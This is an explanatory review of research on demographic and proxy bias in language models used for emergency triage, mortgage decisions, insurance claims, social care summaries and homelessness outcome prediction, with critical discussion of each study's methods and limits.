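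The researchers also changed the name and the gender separately. For DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.57 and changing only the name gave 1.02, so the stated gender matters more than the name. The Gemini-3-Flash figures are harder to trust. Its flip rate was 18% to 19% in all three follow-up tests, regardless of what changed, which is higher than when name and gender changed together. Those tests used a different hosting service from the main experiment, which alone could have altered many answers.

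A swap test leaves proxies untested, even if the result is perfect on copies stripped of explicit identifiers. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, varied details such as whether a patient lives near the hospital, goes home or to a nursing facility after a hospital stay, or always uses the same health system. Young and Matthews cite this work as evidence that such details can trigger bias after explicit identifiers are removed. Some of these details are also medically useful. A patient who left hospital last week may well be at higher risk, so deleting every proxy would remove information that a good nurse would use.

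Telling the models to ignore demographics was less reliable than hiding that information. With the instruction, Gemini-3-Flash's direction ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, but DeepSeek-V3.1's barely changed. The flip rates of Mistral-Small-3.2 and GPT-4.1-Nano roughly tripled or quadrupled, to 34% and 38%.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning reduced all five models' agreement with nurses. Gemini-3-Flash did worst, putting 93% of patients at level 1, the most urgent, which would make its ratings of little use for deciding whom to treat first. Young and Matthews suggest that listing risk factors one by one led the models to treat each as a reason for more urgency.

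A technical fault could have contributed to the large number of level 1 results. The prompt asked for four numbered steps before the final level, and the researchers capped answers at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The software could have misread a step number or a truncated answer as level 1. The paper counts only five answers that the software failed to read, but that count would not include answers it misread.

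Lee, Shang and colleagues also found that reasoning did little to improve accuracy. On the Boston records, GPT-4o's agreement with nurses fell from 0.56 to 0.49 when they told it to think step by step, and to 0.39 when they added detailed guidelines. On Korean records, for which experts had later reviewed the correct triage level, the corresponding figures were 0.60, 0.57 and 0.60. Part of the drop on the Boston records may therefore reflect errors by the nurses, but such errors could not explain Gemini-3-Flash's sharp drop.

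The two studies seem to disagree on bias. Lee, Shang and colleagues took about 190 Boston patients and described each as a man and as a woman from each of six racial groups, which made 2,280 cases. They compared the average triage level that seven models gave each group. Five models showed statistically significant differences by race, and three of those also showed them by sex. The largest gap was in GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, where a lower number means more urgent. That gap shrank from 0.66 to 0.23 with step-by-step reasoning.

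These preferences mostly ran against the usual pattern of disadvantage in health care. The paper describes white men as the lowest priority in every model, but its figures show this in only three of the seven, including one tie. Lee, Shang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but their experiment didn't test this.

Studies disagree about reasoning partly because they use different measures. Random flips raise a flip rate but tend to cancel out in a group average, so reasoning could make a model both more erratic and less biased. That doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3.1's results, because its gap between women and men widened. With reasoning, the woman got the less urgent level in about 33% of pairs and the man in about 24%, a difference of roughly 9 percentage points, up from 4 without reasoning. The direction ratio still fell, from 2.15 to 1.35, because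 the model flipped far more often.

The models also differ. None of the five in EQUITRIAGE was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering. Lee, Shang and colleagues tested an early reasoning model, o3-mini, and found no significant bias by race or sex. But it under-triaged many patients from every group, rating 43% of the Boston patients less urgent than the nurses had.

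### Training a model on local triage records

Aljohani and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 117,000 descriptions of children's emergency visits, labelled with the triage levels nurses had assigned. They compared it with nine other open models on 352 visits. Each model assigned a level from the clinical notes alone, then assigned one again after the researchers added a single line, such as one noting the need for an interpreter. The researchers instructed the models in the prompt to ignore such details.

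Lines about race or language changed about 5% of the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 19% for the original Qwen2.5-7B, 53% for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B and 72% for one version of MedGemma, a model built for medicine. Most models gave the same answer every time the researchers repeated an unchanged prompt, and they excluded one model that didn't, so random variation explains few of these changes.

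But many of the changes had nothing to do with disadvantage. Adding the word "White" changed 16% of the original Qwen model's answers, and "English" changed 19%. Comparing lines with opposite meanings is more informative. When the line described stable housing, that model rated 18% of children less urgent and fewer than 1% more urgent. When it described homelessness, the model rated about 3% less urgent and 16% more urgent. Mentioning an interpreter also tended to raise a child's priority.

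A model that ignores everything in the note can also get a low score on this test, so the researchers added facts that should matter. The fine-tuned model moved every child to a more urgent level when they added that the child was having a seizure, and 90% of children when they added severe pain. EQUITRIAGE lacked this useful check.

Fine-tuning still requires a hospital with many labelled visits, and those labels may reflect nurses' biases. The fine-tuned model also remained sensitive to some irrelevant details. For example, it rated 10.5% of cases as less urgent when a line was added saying that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend. It did well on a second set of 245 handbook-style cases, but its training data had also included 245 such cases, and the paper doesn't establish that the two sets are different.

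### When a change in priority does harm

In the audits by Omar and colleagues and by Aljohani and colleagues, models assigned higher urgency to homeless patients. Neither audit could show whether this would have left patients better or worse off, because that requires knowing how ill they turned out to be.

*Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (Jarrett, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses outcomes to study how stigmatizing information affects models' triage priorities. An audit that swaps only race and sex can't detect the effects of such information. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of pain treatment, proposes testing next whether differences in the doses that models recommend lead to different outcomes.

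The wording of a note may matter as well as its facts. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, compared neutral notes with judgmental ones, such as one in which a patient "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10,'" and report that judgmental language skews models' clinical decisions. Hiding demographic fields would not remove these phrases, so a nurse's distrust of a patient could still affect the model's output, even if the note never mentioned race, housing or mental health.

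### Use in hospitals

Hospitals and patients already use some AI for triage. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) describes symptom checkers that people consult before they go to hospital and decision aids for emergency department staff. Not all of these are language models. Young and Matthews write that hospitals are piloting language models to support triage, and Lee, Shang and colleagues mention early real-world adoption, but neither paper reports results from a live system.

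Existing evaluations of language models for triage use past records, according to *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026). One of them, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, covers 39,375 patients at a university hospital. A large set of records gives a good estimate of how often a model agrees with staff, but it can't show whether nurses would follow the model's advice or correct its mistakes. Mount Sinai, the institution behind the study by Omar and colleagues, was still planning hospital pilots when it published *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*.

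*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed studies of AI tools in general. Under-triage rates ranged from 2% to 17%, and no study reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI. Some studies were small. One covered 126 assessments, and the true rate of serious events could be above 2% even if a sample of that size contained none.

A written case also leaves out much of what a triage nurse uses, such as whether the patient can walk, is struggling to breathe or seems confused. These signs could lead a nurse to overrule a model that has given a woman with chest pain too low a priority, but a busy nurse might accept that priority without checking it. Young and Matthews call for a trial in a real emergency department that compares nurses working with and without a model, which would measure how often each happens.

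## Mortgage underwriting

A mortgage file contains payslips, bank statements, tax returns and a property appraisal. An underwriter reads the file, checks the figures and decides whether to approve the loan. Lenders have a reason to try language models because much of this work is reading.

### What lenders use language models for

The clearest current use is extracting information from documents. National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline* reports that customers of the software company TRUE use language models to pull data from loan files. Staff also use public chatbots in their daily work, according to a product owner at another software firm quoted in National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*.

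Vendors also advertise products that calculate income, audit finished files and automate loan approvals, as in Mortgage News Daily's *Non-Agency U/W, Borrower Retention, AI Governance Tools*. One vendor says its tool cut its own reviews from as much as two hours to about 15 minutes. Ncontracts' *Mortgage Sellers and Servicers* (2026) also describes fraud detection, chatbots and borrower outreach. Many of these products may not be language models, and a sales pitch is weak evidence of what lenders do. A survey cited by Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) in *Hidden in the Reasons* found that 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, but that figure covers all kinds of AI, not only language models.

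None of these sources shows a lender letting a language model approve or refuse mortgages, but extraction can still affect the decision. If the software misses an applicant's second job, her debts will look larger relative to her income, and the lender may refuse her.

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy mortgages from lenders, now set conditions on the use of AI. Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025), issued on December 3, announced a governance framework that took effect on March 3, 2026. The bulletin states aims such as transparency and accountability, while the rules are in Freddie Mac's guide for lenders. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* describes those rules as more prescriptive than Fannie Mae's, with detailed requirements on governance, audit and security.

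Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) is a letter dated April 8 that took effect on August 6. It requires lenders to have written policies on AI, with a named owner who reviews them at least once a year. Lenders must hold their vendors to equally protective standards. If Fannie Mae asks, lenders must promptly disclose what types of AI they use, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Fannie Mae updated the letter on October 21, according to its *Selling Policy Communications* page.

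The April letter tells lenders to obey the law and to follow the principles of "trustworthy and ethical" AI, but it specifies no test for bias. A lender could therefore have a policy, someone responsible for it and an annual review without comparing how its system treats different groups.

### The same applicant in two neighbourhoods

Early experiments on mortgages told the model the applicant's race, which a lender trying to obey the law would not do. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues produced 6,000 applications from 1,000 real loan records by varying race and credit score. Agarwal and colleagues write that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo treated applicants in this study differently by race. A 2025 study by Cook and Kazinnik used simulated applicants and found racial gaps larger than those in historical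 lending.

Agarwal and colleagues changed the neighbourhood in mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders had reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, a US law that makes these records public. Each application came from a census tract, a small statistical area, where at least half of residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. For each one, the researchers found a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level.

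They gave each application to the model twice. An invented pair shows what changed:

| | Minority tract version | White tract version |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's income | 85,000 dollars | 85,000 dollars |
| Loan amount | 320,000 dollars | 320,000 dollars |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 44% | 44% |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90% | 90% |
| Tract income compared with metropolitan area | 84% | 88% |
| Tract minority population | 91% | 17% |

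The study used 8,373 pairs from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Four small open models assessed both versions in each pair under four prompts, producing 267,936 answers. One, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for finance.

The researchers analysed the three kinds of tract separately in each state, which gave 15 comparisons per model. The table shows how many of these comparisons had a statistically significant gap under the standard prompt, and gives one of the larger gaps for each model.

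| Model | Significant gaps | Example | Denied, minority tract | Denied, white tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 15 | Hispanic tracts, New York | 54.7% | 34.0% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 of 15 | Hispanic tracts, New York | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 15 | Black tracts, New York | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 of 15 | Black tracts, Illinois | 49.8% | 47.5% |

The first row shows the largest gap in the study. Across its 373 applications, Llama-3.1-8B denied a net 77 more when the property was in the minority tract. It approved 45.3% of applications with the minority tract and 66.0% with the comparison tract, a ratio of 0.69, which is well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Mistral-7B's decisions hardly depended on the tract. In the comparison for Hispanic tracts in New York, it denied 20.9% of applications in both versions.

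The researchers used the setting that makes a model give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, so random variation between runs can't explain these gaps. But several features of the study's design affect how the gaps should be interpreted.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the neighbourhood as a proxy for race. It is a very direct proxy because the prompt states the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out. A real loan file contains an address, from which a model would have to infer the area's racial make-up. The experiment doesn't show whether an address would have the same effect.

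Tract income changes along with minority share, because the tracts' incomes are matched only to within 10%. Majority-white tracts tend to be richer, so the closest match may be slightly richer than the original more often than slightly poorer. A difference of a few per cent is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, but it could account for some of Qwen2.5-7B's average gap of 4 points. The white tract version is hypothetical, so the researchers could have changed only the minority share and kept income the same.

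Lenders had refused every application in the study, so the gap is a poor estimate of the gap across all applicants, most of whom are much stronger. In 2023, lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for the most common type of home purchase loan. Models might approve strong applicants regardless of tract, which would make the overall gap smaller. The study also can't show which version of an application received the right decision. Llama-3.1-8B approved 45% of the New York applicants from Hispanic tracts, but nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

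The prompt also left out the applicant's credit score, savings and employment history, because the public records don't contain them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. The police dispatch study by Guey and colleagues supports that concern, since bias largely disappeared when the facts made the answer clear. The tract might affect a model's output much less if the prompt included a full credit report.

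All four models in the study have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. A lender would be more likely to use a larger commercial model, and the study doesn't show how one would behave. It does show that some models, including one built for finance, change lending decisions when given the racial make-up of a neighbourhood.

### The reasons for a denial

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant can use the stated reason to decide what to do next. If her debts are too high relative to her income, she can pay off a car loan or apply for a smaller mortgage. If she has too little cash, she can save for longer. If the stated reason is wrong, she might try to repair a credit record that was never the problem. If the reason is only "other", she can't tell what to fix or dispute. Federal rules require lenders to state specific reasons.

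Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked the models to choose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report. They compared the two versions of each application only where the model had denied both, so the applicant and the decision were the same. These are some of the larger differences under the standard prompt:

| Reason | Model and tracts | Cited, minority tract | Cited, white tract |
|---|---|---|---|
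| Collateral | Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Insufficient cash | Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Hispanic, New York | 35.3% | 18.0% |
| Credit history | Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Black, Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Incomplete application | Qwen2.5-7B, Black, Illinois | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| Other | Mistral-7B, Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for the minority tract, even though the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the home's value) was the same in both versions. The prompt contained no credit history. There was some justification for Qwen2.5-7B's description of the applications as incomplete, since they lacked a credit score, but the score was missing from both versions.

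An audit of Mistral-7B's decisions would have found almost no disparity, but its reasons for denial differed between minority and white tracts. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for denying the minority tract version of an application and 2.56 for the white tract version. It also cited "other" far more often for the minority tract version, although that comparison is based on at most 78 applications. Across the study, it cited "other" significantly more often for the minority tract in 11 of the 15 comparisons.

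These differences may not show why a model denied the loan, because each model gave its decision first and its reasons afterwards, so the reasons could be ones that only sounded plausible. The list of reasons also had no entry for the neighbourhood, so if the tract affected the decision, "other" may have been the closest available answer, though it would be no more useful to the applicant.

The researchers also compared the models' reasons with the original lender's. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of reasons on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lender cited only debt and the model cited debt, collateral and "other", the similarity is 1/3. Averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Poor agreement is unsurprising because the lender had seen a credit report that the model lacked.

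For three of the models, agreement was slightly worse for the minority tract version, by 0.008 to 0.023 on average. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the models made up the additional reasons and did not reproduce the lender's reasoning. That inference is reasonable for these applicants, but the measure falls whenever a model adds a reason the lender didn't give. Real lenders also show disparities. A Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis analysis, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that lenders gave "other" as a reason more often, and collateral less often, to applicants of colour than to comparable white applicants. The models showed the same pattern for "other" but the opposite pattern for collateral.

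### Telling the model to be fair

The researchers tried three additions to the prompt. A general instruction told the model to make unbiased decisions and comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. An explicit instruction said that neighbourhood demographics and other tract characteristics must not influence the decision or the reasons. A third told the model to act as a fair-lending examiner and warned that using demographics would be illegal. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

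| Model | Standard | Explicit | General | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

These averages weight the 15 comparisons equally, although one covers 44 applications and another covers 1,690. Weighted by number of applications, Llama-3.1-8B's standard gap is still large, at about 10.4 points.

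No instruction reduced the gap in all four models. The explicit instruction worked best, more than halving the gap for Llama-3.1-8B and widening it only slightly for Qwen2.5-7B. The examiner prompt widened the gap in three of the four models.

The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for denials. Under the general instruction, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average of 4.39 reasons for denying the Illinois applications with Black tracts and 5.21 for denying their white tract versions, reversing its usual pattern. But it cited "other" in 68.1% of the denials with Black tracts, compared with 41.7% of those with white tracts. Llama-3.1-8B showed no gap in how often it cited credit history under the standard prompt, but showed one under all three instructions.

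Two of the three instructions against bias increased the disparity in "other" and the third reduced it, although Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such instructions increase it. Across all four models, the number of comparisons in which "other" was significantly more common for the minority tract rose from 20 to 35 with the general instruction and to 29 with the examiner prompt. It fell to 15 with the explicit instruction, according to their detailed results. Naming the facts to ignore seems to have worked better than asking for fairness in general.

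These comparisons also call for caution because the researchers wrapped every prompt in the same chat format, which was not the one Llama-3.1, Mistral or Qwen2.5 had learned during training. They put the instructions in the system message, the part of a prompt that sets the model's overall behaviour, and an unfamiliar format can change how strongly a model follows that message. The same instructions might work better or worse in a system that uses each model's own format.

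Leaving the tract's minority share out of the prompt would be a simpler remedy than any of these instructions. If both tract lines were removed, the two versions would be identical, and so would the answers. An address is harder to leave out because the lender needs it to value the home.

### The layout of the prompt

An applicant's result can also depend on how the software writes out her details. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested ten open models on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They serialized each record in several ways, including these three, shown here for the invented care assistant from the first section:

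| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| JSON, a standard data format | {age: 34, job: care assistant, housing: rented, term: 36 months} |
| GReaT | age is 34, job is care assistant, housing is rented, term is 36 months |
| LIFT | A 34-year-old care assistant who rents her home wants to borrow money over 36 months. |

When applicants' records were given as JSON with no labelled examples, every language model had a lower F1 score than a basic logistic regression. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Most language models did no better than a rule that gave every applicant the same answer. A few combinations of model and format did slightly better than the regression, for example with the GReaT format on the Ghanaian records and with plain text on the German ones. Writing the records as natural sentences helped some models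 on some records but brought no general improvement.

Including two to eight examples in the prompt improved average performance in all three countries, but the effect on fairness was less predictable. With eight examples, the equal opportunity gap between women and men exceeded 10 percentage points for some formats on the Ghanaian records.

Azime and colleagues also report that models fine-tuned for finance were more biased. One of these, FinMA-7B-full, had an equal opportunity gap of 16 points on the German records. But a baseline that guessed at random had gaps of 38 points on the same records and 35 on the American ones, both larger than any language model's gap with the JSON format. Random guessing favours neither sex, so gaps that large must come from chance or a mistake in the calculation. The test sets were also small, with roughly 120 to 290 applicants each. The study is good evidence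 that layout affects accuracy, but weak evidence about which format or model is fairer.

Other models appeared perfectly fair. LLaMA-3-8B had gaps of zero in all three countries, probably because it gave everyone the same answer. GPT-3.5 did nearly the same on German credit records.

An insurance study found that the contents of the prompt also matter for larger commercial models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues gave six models 1,388 vehicle claims, each with a photograph of the accident and details of the vehicle. They listed the claimant's gender as male, female, non-binary or not specified, and varied whether the prompt included the claimant's name and a written account of the accident.

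When the prompt included all the information, no model treated men and women significantly differently. GPT-4o valued claims $128 to $288 higher when the prompt gave a name but did not specify gender. Without the name, that difference disappeared and the model favoured non-binary claimants over men. GPT-4o had seven significant disparities and GPT-5 had one, while Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had none.

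"Not specified" describes an empty field rather than a group of people, so a higher payment in that case is an odd kind of bias. Still, an insurer whose form allows that answer would pay some customers more for giving it. Huang and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the model's version changes. Their results also support testing each prompt layout, because a company might remove names to protect privacy without expecting any effect on payouts.

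### Checking prices against repayments

To check whether a lender's decisions were right, an auditor needs to know what happened to the loans. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses this information for a large American online lending platform. The platform used a conventional machine-learning model, not a language model, to approve and price personal loans with no human involvement. The model didn't use race or gender.

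The audit is based on the economist Gary Becker's idea that if a lender prices risk accurately, its loans should be about equally profitable for every group. If one group's loans earn more than another's, the lender is probably charging the first group too much for its risk relative to the second.

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 at 15% interest to 100 people in group A and 100 in group B. Five people in group A and seven in group B repay nothing.

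| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lent | 100,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars |
| People who repay 1,150 dollars | 95 | 93 |
| Total repaid | 109,250 dollars | 106,950 dollars |
| Return | 9.25% | 6.95% |

Everyone pays the same rate, which is lower than group B's risk would justify. The lender would have to charge group B about 17.5% to earn the same return from both groups. By this test, the lender is fair only if it charges the riskier group more.

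Real borrowers repay monthly, and some stop partway through. Coots and colleagues therefore added up each group's payments month by month and calculated the internal rate of return, the rate $r$ that solves

$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $P$ is the total amount lent to the group, $C_t$ is what its members repay in month $t$, and $T$ is the last month. They converted the monthly rate into an annual one.

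Across 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, the platform earned 7.7% a year from Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% from white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% from women and 8.3% from men. On this measure, Black borrowers and men received relatively cheap loans, and women paid too much.

Comparing default rates would have been simpler but could mislead. A lender might accept everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most accepted applicants in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have 8%, the second group will default more often, even though the lender applied the same rule to both. Comparing profits avoids this problem because riskier borrowers pay higher interest rates.

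The platform's practice of seeking extra profit for taking more risk can't explain the result. Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, so the platform aimed for higher returns from them but got lower ones. Coots and colleagues also considered whether these groups were better at shopping around and accepting only good offers. They found the same pattern when they estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for.

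The most likely cause is poor calibration. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same inputs. That model predicted too few defaults for Black borrowers and slightly too many for women. The platform's interest rates fit this explanation, since at any given rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

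Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected its calibration but barely changed its AUC, which rose from 0.665 to 0.667. With this model, approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women, and average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers. Using such a model would be illegal because it would be disparate treatment. But the existing price gaps could amount to disparate impact under fair-lending law as Coots and colleagues describe it. Federal regulators have since been rolling back the disparate-impact doctrine.

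This result is compatible with the mortgage experiment because Coots and colleagues studied only the prices of loans that the platform had made. A lender could refuse qualified Black applicants at random, price the remaining loans accurately and still pass their test. The researchers also had to estimate race and gender from applicants' details, since lenders generally can't collect that information for personal loans. Errors in those estimates probably make the differences look smaller than they are.

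The two audits also use different definitions of fair treatment. Agarwal and colleagues treat any response to a neighbourhood's racial make-up as a disparity, while under the profit test, treatment is fair as long as the price matched the risk.

Lenders already have the payment records needed for the profit test, so they could apply it to a language model that sets prices. But a complete record for a three-year loan takes three years, and the lender may well have replaced the model by then.

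## Summaries of care records and housing casenotes

A social worker who takes over an 85-year-old's case may inherit decades of notes, too many to read before the first visit. A language model can summarize them in a paragraph. The person who decides how much help to offer may rely on that summary, even though it contains no score or recommendation.

### The same person described as a woman and as a man

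In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether language models' summaries of care records depend on gender. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, used the records of older people who received care from a London council between 2010 and 2020. The study used the "pen portraits" in these records, in which social workers describe a person's needs in their own words.

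Llama 3, a model from Meta, rewrote each portrait with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "her flat" became "his flat". Rickman left out portraits that would not make sense after the change, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy, and discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in length. This left 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, which dated from 2019 and served as a benchmark.

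Rickman used two existing programs to score how positive the language was, after rejecting a third that gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original notes. The two programs rated Gemma's summaries of women as slightly more positive than those of men, by 0.042 and 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. A summary that leaves out illnesses will tend to sound more positive, so the higher scores are no advantage to the women. The two programs' scores also barely correlated with each other (0.09), so word counts are better evidence.

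The table shows how often the two newer models used terms related to four themes. The original notes contained the same number of these terms for each gender.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
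| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. Llama 3's counts for men and women differed by less than 1.5% on every theme, and it used no individual word significantly more for either gender.

Gemma also used different words for men and women. "Unable" appeared 373 times in men's summaries and 276 times in women's, and "complex" appeared 167 times in men's and 105 times in women's. Of the 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men. Gemma more often described women as coping "despite" their problems.

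One pair of summaries described an 84-year-old who lived alone. The man's version mentioned a complex medical history, poor mobility and the lack of a care package. The woman's version described her as independent and able to manage her personal care despite her limitations. In another pair, the man was hospitalised after a fall and treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had a fall and unspecified health complications.

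A single pair of summaries proves little, because two summaries of the same note would also differ. The totals are more convincing, and Rickman found the same pattern in about 400 invented case notes. But each model summarised every note six times, so the counts are not independent, and the tests on the four themes probably overstate how certain the differences are. The differences in wording also affected only a minority of people. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so "complex" appeared in at most 4.5% of the men's and 2.8% of the women's.

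Part of the gap may come from how Gemma opened its summaries. It often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing him. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. With a 50-token limit, describing the document could leave too little room for medical details. An instruction to leave out such openings might narrow the gap, but the study did not test one.

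Rickman also searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses in all the summaries, so Gemma's summaries differed by gender mainly because they left out women's health problems, not because they invented problems for men.

The gender differences in the older models' summaries were inconsistent. BART used more subjective language about men, but it also ended one woman's summary by saying that she continued to make unwise decisions about her care, a statement missing from the corresponding summary for a man. The word "unwise" appeared 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could change how a care worker treats someone.

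### From milder wording to less care

Councils in England allocate care according to need, which in practice means need as staff perceive it. Suppose a manager has one urgent assessment visit left this week and has read only the summaries of the two 84-year-olds. The man seems to be struggling without help and the woman seems to be coping, so he gets the visit. Her summary may contain no false statement for anyone to correct. If it goes into her official record, the next person to review her case starts from the same impression, and she may get fewer hours of care or get them later.

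Rickman did not observe any of these steps. No social worker used the summaries, and Rickman had no data on how much care anyone received as a result. A face-to-face assessment should correct some of the false impression, though Rickman doubts it would correct all of it. The effect would probably be largest when the person deciding on care has never met the client.

The findings are also specific to the model versions tested. After the study came out, Google said that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. Llama 3's good result may not carry over to other documents, since Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. The portraits were at most 500 words long, far shorter than the records that councils most want to condense.

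### Predicting who will find housing

Outreach workers who help homeless people also write notes after each meeting. *Optimal Causal Annotations* (2025) describes how hundreds of these workers in New York City look for people sleeping outside, get to know them over months and try to connect them with housing. There are soon too many notes to analyse by hand.

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, tested whether language models could use such notes to predict where a person would end up living. Their data covered 471 clients of a nonprofit whose staff had seen them at least once a month from 2019 to 2021. The outcome was the best placement each client had reached by 2021:

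| Level | Placement |
|---|---|
| 0 | Still on the streets |
| 1 | Other temporary placement, such as a hospital |
| 2 | Shelter or transitional housing |
| 3 | Permanent supportive housing |

Each prompt listed facts such as the client's age range, race, gender, number of earlier meetings with staff and best placement before 2019. Some prompts also included a model-written summary of the client's earlier casenotes. The researchers tested two Llama models, with 17 billion and 70 billion parameters, and compared them with a random forest that used only the tabular data.

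They measured fairness for men and women, and for white clients, Black clients and clients of other races. With four outcomes, they needed an equal opportunity gap for each level $c$ and group $g$:

$$d(c,g) = \left| P(\hat{Y}=c \mid Y=c, G=g) - P(\hat{Y}=c \mid Y=c) \right|$$

If a model correctly identifies 60% of all clients who reached a shelter but only 45% of the women who did, the gap for women at level 2 is 15 percentage points. The table gives the average and largest gaps in percentage points.

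| Model | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17B, zero-shot | 33.1% | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| 17B, zero-shot, with summaries | 47.0% | 4.4 | 12.5 |
| 70B, zero-shot | 23.2% | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| 70B, zero-shot, with summaries | 30.8% | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 7.1 | 20.9 |
| 70B, fine-tuned, with summaries | 68.6% | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 7.1 | 17.4 |

Without labels, the larger model did slightly worse than picking one of the four levels at random. Its small average gap is weak evidence of fairness, because the zero-shot models tended to predict a shelter regardless of the client's details.

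Accuracy tripled after fine-tuning on the nonprofit's own records, which taught the model what usually happened to these clients, including how many stayed on the streets. But fine-tuning alone also widened the gaps. The data included about four men for every woman, so the model had fewer examples of women to learn from, and it identified their outcomes correctly less often than men's.

Fine-tuning improved both accuracy and fairness only when the prompts included casenote summaries. With summaries, accuracy was 68.6%, up from 30.8% for the zero-shot model given the same summaries. The average gap fell from 3.9 points to 2.1, and the largest gap fell slightly. One plausible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that summaries distinguish between clients whose rows in the table look alike, so the model depends less on patterns it learned mostly from men. The model may also learn from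 the labels which details in a summary matter for housing. In the zero-shot models, adding summaries raised accuracy but increased the average gap.

The main weakness is the small test set. The researchers held out 15% of the clients for testing, or about 71 people, perhaps 14 of them women, spread over four outcomes. If four of those women had stayed on the streets, changing the prediction for one of them would shift the women's rate for that outcome by 25 points. The drop in the largest gap from 20.9 to 9.7 could therefore reflect one or two people. The fine-tuned model's lead over the random forest is about six clients, which could also be due to chance.

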